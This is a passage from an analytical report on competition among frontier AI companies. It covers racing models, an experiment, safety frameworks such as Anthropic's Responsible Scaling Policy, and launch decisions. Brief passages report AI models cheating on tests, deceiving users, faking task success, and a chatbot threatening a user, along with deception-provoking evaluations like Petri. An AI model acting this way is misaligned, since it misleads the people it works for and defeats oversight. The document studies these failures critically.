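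1. A player who waits watches the rival deploy at once. If the rival would wait too, the delay would leave time for safety research. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 would save each player an expected $2 trillion when D is $20 trillion, and the size of the disaster would matter again.
2. The danger is the same whoever deploys.
3. The disaster costs both players the same amount.
4. The winner takes nearly everything. If the follower got a quarter of the value, the threshold in the example would double to $250 billion. If the follower got half, nobody would have any reason to hurry.

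Tan is mainly thinking of the United States and China, and assumes that whichever country loses their race could no longer act independently. Frontier AI companies currently sell competing models to many of the same customers, so the fourth assumption fits them less well, though some of their leaders may expect it to become true.

Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not serve as a warning, because the prize would be just as large afterwards. He overlooks that an accident might change how likely the players think a larger one is, or lead governments to step in. In his model, liability can still make the leader more cautious, because a penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. The penalty would have to be twice D to restore full caution, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much as collateral against global ruin.

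The second assumption matters most for safety-minded companies, because few of them believe it. If a company thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, a new term appears in its favor for going first:

D × (q for itself − q for its rival)

Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If a company thinks it has an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 70 percent chance, the premium for a disaster that would cost $20 trillion is 10 percent of that, or $2 trillion. For a disaster ten times as large, it is $20 trillion. A company that thinks it is safer than its rival therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it expects a catastrophe to be.

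Anthropic has used a version of this argument. *When AI builds itself* quotes the company's June 2026 warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. That may well be right, but not every company can be more cautious than its rivals, and Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their part in the race this way. Even a small misjudgment can matter. In the $20 trillion example, a company that overrates its own safety by one percentage point overestimates the value of deploying first by $200 billion.

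### What one more month of delay costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a racing company to accept the delay. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the company chooses how much goes to capability research.

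Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11 percent. Some of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and some from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both, and it accumulates with time. A year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's calibration, the extra research usually lowers the risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

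He calls the resulting reduction in total hazard the *value of a month*. A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if this value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where the symbols have the following meanings.

- N is the number of companies, here three.
- r is the discount rate, the fraction of value lost when a payoff arrives a month later. It is 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.
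- κ, the Greek letter kappa, measures how much arriving early helps a company win the commercial prize. Gan's value is 0.075 a month, at which a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, here 0.5. It has nothing to do with circles. The companies share the other half equally, whoever wins the prize.

The formula can be illustrated with one company that is deciding whether to wait a month while its two rivals go ahead. If it waits, it loses 0.25 percent of its expected value because it is paid later. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by one twentieth, from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent. Since the prize makes up half of the company's expected value, this lowers that value by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. The company's own models create only a third of the industry's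 hazard, so waiting alone achieves only a third of the reduction that would come if all three companies waited. The value of a month must therefore be three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the company will wait.

This hurdle has three parts:

| Part | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard that falls on the other companies | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
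| The contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

If a common rule makes all three companies wait, none falls behind, so the only remaining loss from delay is the 0.25 percent for discounting. The industry as a whole also bears the entire hazard. The three companies together would therefore gain far more than they lost from a month of delay worth 4 percent, but none of them would accept that delay alone.

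The next table shows the results. Research means the share of computing power that each company spends on making models more capable.

| Situation | Research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
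| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months are assumptions. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, which chose them by judgment. He also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and then chose the value of κ that produces that share. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore an unmeasured remainder, the part that discounting and the hazard to others could not explain.

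The companies in Gan's model also know how dangerous their work is. If real companies race this fast, they may care about winning as much as he infers, or they may think the danger is smaller than 75 percent. A company that underestimates the danger also underestimates the value of a month's delay, so it will go fast even for a much smaller prize. The overconfidence discussed earlier could therefore explain some of the speed that Gan attributes to competition.

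The results are sensitive to these choices. The racing companies' chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent, but it would be 49 percent if κ were half as large and 81 percent if κ were twice as large. Gan also repeats the calculations with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle then falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed speed, because discounting and the hazard to others would already push the companies past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent, although those questions weren't about a takeoff at full speed.

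There is also no single correct way to divide the danger between the contest and each company's failure to count all of the hazard it creates, because the two causes multiply each other. If Gan removes the contest first, this alone achieves 91 percent of the reduction in catastrophe probability that a common rule would bring. If he first makes each company count all of its hazard, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. At the lower danger level, the figures are 69 and 20 percent.

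In Gan's model, if one careful company among three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. That is a large effect for one company, if the figures are anywhere near right. But catastrophe would still be more likely than not, and by Gan's formula for the contest, the company's own chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would respond, since in their model a convincing commitment to caution by one company should make its competitors slow down too.

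Spending more on safety helps less than one might expect because racing companies would use some of the extra protection to go faster. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. Gan finds one case in which companies slow down fully without a common rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger it added. He acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals would read what they published.

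The common rule is only what would be best for the companies. Gan leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would gain from better models, so the 6 percent that remains doesn't tell us how much risk is acceptable. He also assumes each company picks one research share and keeps it, whereas a real company could watch its rivals and change its share.

In nearly all of these models, danger increases with the number of companies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share the assumption that being first is very valuable.

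### Putting people in a race

Models show what would follow if companies behaved as assumed, but not whether people actually behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company developing a technology against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid better immediately:

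| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose from zero in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

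In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. Each is tempted to play Unsafe just once, because doing so while the other stays Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. But if both always play Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and participants often chose Unsafe even in the 90 percent group.

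Across 2,888 decisions, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. When the two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it again later.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. In another version, the effect was a little smaller and could easily have been due to chance. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead instead raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

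The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that the results don't establish cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how the same people would have behaved alone. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on others, which should make the company less cautious than these participants. But company leaders have lawyers, colleagues and months to think, whereas the participants were deciding over small sums in an online game.

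The experiment does support one part of the theory, that people in a race respond to their rival's last move. This can make the race safer as well as more dangerous, because participants were also more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had played Safe.

### The race to the top

Competition can also make companies more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a company may hold back to let its rivals experiment and learn from the results. Waiting can let it learn about a new kind of product's flaws from its rivals' customers. However, the paper also finds that an advantage from moving first can make companies deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar.

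Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy its precautions, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top." It expects talented people to prefer a company that is both successful and careful, some customers to ask other companies for the same standards, and regulators to see that the precautions are practical. Rivals would then have commercial reasons to adopt them. But rivals have little reason to copy a company that is losing, so the careful company must stay near the front, which means building the kind of system it fears.

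In Gan's calibration, adding a third competitor raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. A safety-minded company that joined two others in order to lead by example would therefore have to lower the risk by 22 percentage points, through its example or its research, just to offset the effect of joining. This estimate depends on all of Gan's assumptions, and it does not apply if the company would only replace a less careful one.

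Some evidence suggests that models have become better behaved. Jan Leike leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that an earlier generation of models gave cause for concern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 often deceived or lied. Both companies had trained their models heavily by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful results, and researchers had feared that more of it would produce more deception. Leike now thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

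Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, credits competition with part of the improvement in models' behavior. He cites results from Petri, a program that tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery in realistic conversations with a model, then has another model score the result. Over 2025, misbehavior scores fell substantially for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Rinehart describes xAI as "a different story altogether". He argues that the pressure to release new models gave companies a strong reason to build better tools for finding and fixing bad behavior.

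Such scores call for some caution. Leike values Petri partly because it gives developers a number to improve. That is useful, but developers may end up improving the number more than the behavior, particularly as models get better at recognizing tests. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 came after a year of better scores.

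People who study the models closely also disagree about how well they behave. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" despite its title. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the author thinks that current models often try to look as though they have succeeded at a task instead of succeeding at it. He doesn't think this is deliberate sabotage, but he believes it would eventually lead to an existential catastrophe if nobody fixed it.

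Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model may be pleasant and useful in nearly every conversation yet have a fault that becomes dangerous when people trust it with much more. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) roughly agrees. More capable models have also become better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike makes the related point that a solvable problem still needs somebody to solve it.

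Even a real improvement would not prove that rivals had copied Anthropic. Customers dislike a programming assistant that lies about whether its code works, so every company has its own reason to fix that, as Tsoy's model would predict. Trout observes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product. He expects fierce competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but not catastrophic ones.

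Safety frameworks are a better test of whether companies copy each other, because customers rarely ask for them. Anthropic often cites its own framework as an example that others followed, and the number of companies that now have one lends this some support. But in April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objected in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* that Meta had taken 17 months longer than Anthropic to publish one. That delay is almost as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario, which lasts 18 months.

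Adler agrees that competition can make companies safer. When ChatGPT began flattering its users that spring, for example, OpenAI was working on fixes within days. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top would be enough. But he objects that pressure to become safer does not ensure that every company acts safely. Some companies will copy safer competitors late, some will copy only their least expensive practices, and some may not copy them at all. If any one company could cause a catastrophe, the danger depends heavily on the least careful one, which is also the least likely to be influenced by a good example. Adler therefore wants minimum safety practices that every frontier developer has to follow.

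## Written safety commitments

A frontier developer can set its own minimum safety standard without waiting for a law. If it writes the standard down while the danger is still distant, it decides what to do before a rival's release or a cash shortage gives it a reason to think the danger is small. Safety frameworks are the main attempt to set such standards in advance.

### How a safety framework works

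In a safety framework, a company first names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. It then sets a test for that capability, lists the safeguards a model with it would need, and adds a rule for stopping if those safeguards aren't ready.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. It required Anthropic to test models without their safety training, since an attacker might get around that training. Anthropic then had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get seriously useful help from the model. If it couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as dangerous, even without proof that it was.

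A dangerous model needed protection against misuse, such as filters that block harmful questions and answers. It also needed protection against theft of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. If these safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it had to replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It also had to pause training of any other model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

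The procedure is demanding, but Anthropic controls nearly every step of it. The company designs the tests and interprets the results. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are adequate. They may ask outside experts for comments, but no outsider has a veto. The board can also amend the policy.

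### What makes a promise hold

A promise restrains a company only if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose keeping a promise requires a three-month pause that would cost $10 billion in lost business, while breaking it would cost $30 billion in legal trouble and lost customers and staff if outsiders found out. A company that cares only about money will keep its word if it thinks the chance of exposure is more than one in three. Vague wording lowers that chance, because outsiders can't prove a breach if they can't tell what the company promised.

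The company can also avoid a breach by changing the text, so the promise holds only if amending it, like breaking it, would cost more than $10 billion. This is harder to ensure, because a company can amend a promise before it has to act on it and give respectable reasons, some of which may be true. Leaders who hate going back on their word will keep promises that a purely selfish company would break, but even they may feel free to revise a rule they think was a mistake.

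### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy addressed catastrophes that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

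The only stated exception to the commitment to pause was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that would soon cause a global catastrophe. A footnote ruled out making an exception on the grounds that other companies' models were already just as dangerous. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

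The policy then changed several times. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found a few lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late. It deserves some credit for reporting a delay that outsiders would probably never have noticed. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

The same revision widened the exception for emergencies. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Few people seem to have noticed that this made the promise to pause depend on what rivals did.

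In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for the first time. That same month it amended the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the model weights. The amendment may have been sensible, since stopping such people is very difficult. But a requirement gives outsiders little assurance if the company can narrow it in the same month it first has to comply.

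By early 2026, Anthropic was having trouble applying another threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On February 10 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

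Version 3.0 also dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the strictest future ones, such as protecting model weights against well-resourced state hackers, into recommendations. It writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

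It still promises to delay very capable models in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the frontier can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
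| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's own list does not include the last row, which covers the case missing from the other rows. Companies are most likely to race in that case.

Anthropic can go ahead with a model it considers dangerous, but it has to disclose the danger. It promises to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

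### Why Anthropic changed it

As racing models would predict, Anthropic's main stated reason is that careless rivals would set the pace if it paused alone. It adds that a developer that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic (2026) adds in its announcement of the new version that the tests were much less decisive than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

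Anthropic also found governments less interested in safety than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards its old policy implied may be impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND has described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay stating his own views. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

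When a company enforces its own stopping rule, it loses more from an honest test result if the rule is strict. Anthropic dealt with this problem by loosening its rule. It could instead have given the decision to someone who would lose nothing from a pause, although Anthropic points out that there are no well-established organizations for reviewing its risk assessments. It later took a step in that direction, in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticism but can't block a model.

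Karnofsky also doubts that any frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He helped invent these policies in 2023 and says a voluntary pause was never one of their core goals. If he is right, the old promise offered less protection than it seemed to, so the public lost less when Anthropic withdrew it. But it would also mean that policymakers and employees spent more than two years with a mistaken idea of what would happen in an emergency. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

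Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively, then warmed to it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and that Anthropic will still mostly be "grading its own homework." But they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has.

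According to Karnofsky, the old policy did make Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, because a public goal got many busy teams to cooperate. He found that the policy worked best when its targets were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic says it could meet the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, but it withdrew the commitment that might have made it lose its place at the frontier.

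Withdrawing the commitment seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Some people lost trust in the company, but Anthropic says investors valued it at $965 billion in a later funding round. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has made no promise to do so. This may be sincere, and Anthropic did pause some training that summer, but nobody could show that the company had broken a promise to consider pausing.

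### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

Anthropic's main rivals also leave themselves room to respond to less careful developers. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

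The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. The company presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is the more demanding of the two because OpenAI starts with a requirement and needs a reason to relax it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for doing so. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, each further release may appear to add little danger. Several companies could therefore lower their safeguards one after another, each claiming to have made almost no difference.

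Clauses like these are reasonable for any one company, since stopping alone may achieve little. But together they let the least careful developer loosen the rules for everyone else. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that expert reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

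### How well companies have kept their word

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their written commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers promises that companies made in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it reports its models' limitations. They answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

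The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had only joined in July 2024, came last with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that keeps its security arrangements secret, perhaps wisely, could score badly. Some of the companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same things before it made them. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the White House, which had created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

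At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that already had a framework and another 13 that had promised one. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, only 12 companies in all had published one. This means at most eight of the 13 had kept their promise, although it only required them to publish a document.

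The documents are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated all twelve for SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores were low, which the researchers concede may be natural for a young field judged by the standards of industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept the commitment.

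The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, or 2.66 points, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI had 2.28 points and Google DeepMind 2.01, each a C. The French developer Mistral, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and xAI all failed. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, and the institute may grade strictly because it has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The ranking is probably more informative than the grades, but it isn't very stable. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

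We can't tell from a good grade on any of these measures whether a company would stop when stopping was expensive. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, but by then it had reportedly failed to keep a more costly promise.

### Promises of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

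Anthropic's disclosure that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026 is not directly comparable with OpenAI's promise of 20 percent, because the two figures are shares of different things. OpenAI's was a share of all the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, including what it needed to serve customers. An AI company's computing power grows quickly, so this fixed amount would shrink as a share of the total. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000 units over the four years the promise covered, the promised 20 units would be 2 percent of the total.

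Anthropic's 6 percent figure excludes the computing power used to serve customers. If research used half of the company's computing power, safety would get 3 percent of the total, a little below the 5 percent that Gan assumes in his model of the race. The figure also covers only one week, which may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Its prospectus gives no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times.

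More importantly, OpenAI's figure was a promise that sounded precise but came without a schedule or published accounts, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left. Anthropic's figure is a measurement, and the company has not committed to any particular share. If it published the same measurement every month, however, outsiders could at least see whether the share going to safety research was falling.

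### A promise kept at a price

Anthropic kept one commitment in 2026 when it was expensive to do so. Its contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Amodei refused in the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

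President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in sales. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But the Pentagon had also acted under a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in an appeals court in Washington. On April 8 that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

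This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money and accept a powerful government's hostility for a principle. It is weaker evidence that they would stop training a model. The limits on surveillance and weapons were clear and the public was watching, so any retreat would have been obvious and embarrassing. Anthropic lost a customer by keeping the limits, but it did not have to let a competitor build a better model first.

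The refusal also didn't deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours and said it contained similar limits. The limits Anthropic was defending were themselves what remained of a broader restriction. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic among several companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

### Which promises are now law

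California, New York and the European Union have made parts of these voluntary frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Developers can still change their frameworks, but they must publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

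Both laws make it slightly riskier to break a promise. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in about every nine minutes. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Neither law specifies which safeguards a dangerous model needs or requires a company to promise a pause, so a developer that wants fewer obligations can write a less demanding framework.

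Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet these legal requirements, so a court is less likely to treat every sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy as legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the largest risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. For the company with $60 billion in revenue, that would be $1.8 billion, or about eleven days' sales. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, whose signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This comes closest to a legal stopping rule, but the signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

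Anthropic credits voluntary frameworks, including its own, with helping to shape these laws, and that influence is probably the frameworks' most lasting effect. Karnofsky observes that governments can much more easily require what companies already do than what none of them does yet. Publishing a framework was common practice before it became compulsory. If companies now give up their commitments to pause, legislators may find it harder to require a pause later.

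## Release decisions under pressure

Written safety rules are easy for a company to follow until they get in the way of a launch, so its decisions at that point are better evidence of how seriously it takes safety than its documents are. A full account of each case would cover what the company knew, what it had promised, what rivals were doing, who decided, what the company gave up, and whether it acted before or after harm. Outsiders can seldom learn all six, and most of what they do learn comes from the companies themselves.

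### Two early launches

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited number of users on February 7, 2023, one day after Google announced a competing chatbot. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. The Bing chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within ten days it had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions.

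Microsoft had some warning. The previous November, a tester had complained on one of its public forums that the chatbot was rude, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing. The two companies also had a joint safety board to review such releases, but according to the New York Times, Microsoft tested an early version in India without the board's approval.

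On February 17 Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, and it began relaxing the limit four days later. Fixing mistakes after launch is defensible for a search assistant, because an offensive message does limited harm and the company can change the program the same week, but it is a bad way to find out whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Five months earlier, in its first Preparedness Framework, it had promised to test new models for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI compressed these tests into about a week to meet the launch date and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. It rated the model medium risk,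 low enough to release under its rules.

OpenAI did run the tests, so it arguably kept its promise. But a company that sets the launch date first will need alarming results to change its plans, and a hurried test is less likely to produce them. No disaster followed, and the public learned of the hurry only because employees talked.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems, but did not offer the model to the public. Less than two months earlier, it had dropped its general promise to pause. Since February, OpenAI had been selling a model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore gave up sales in a competitive market before anyone had reported harm.

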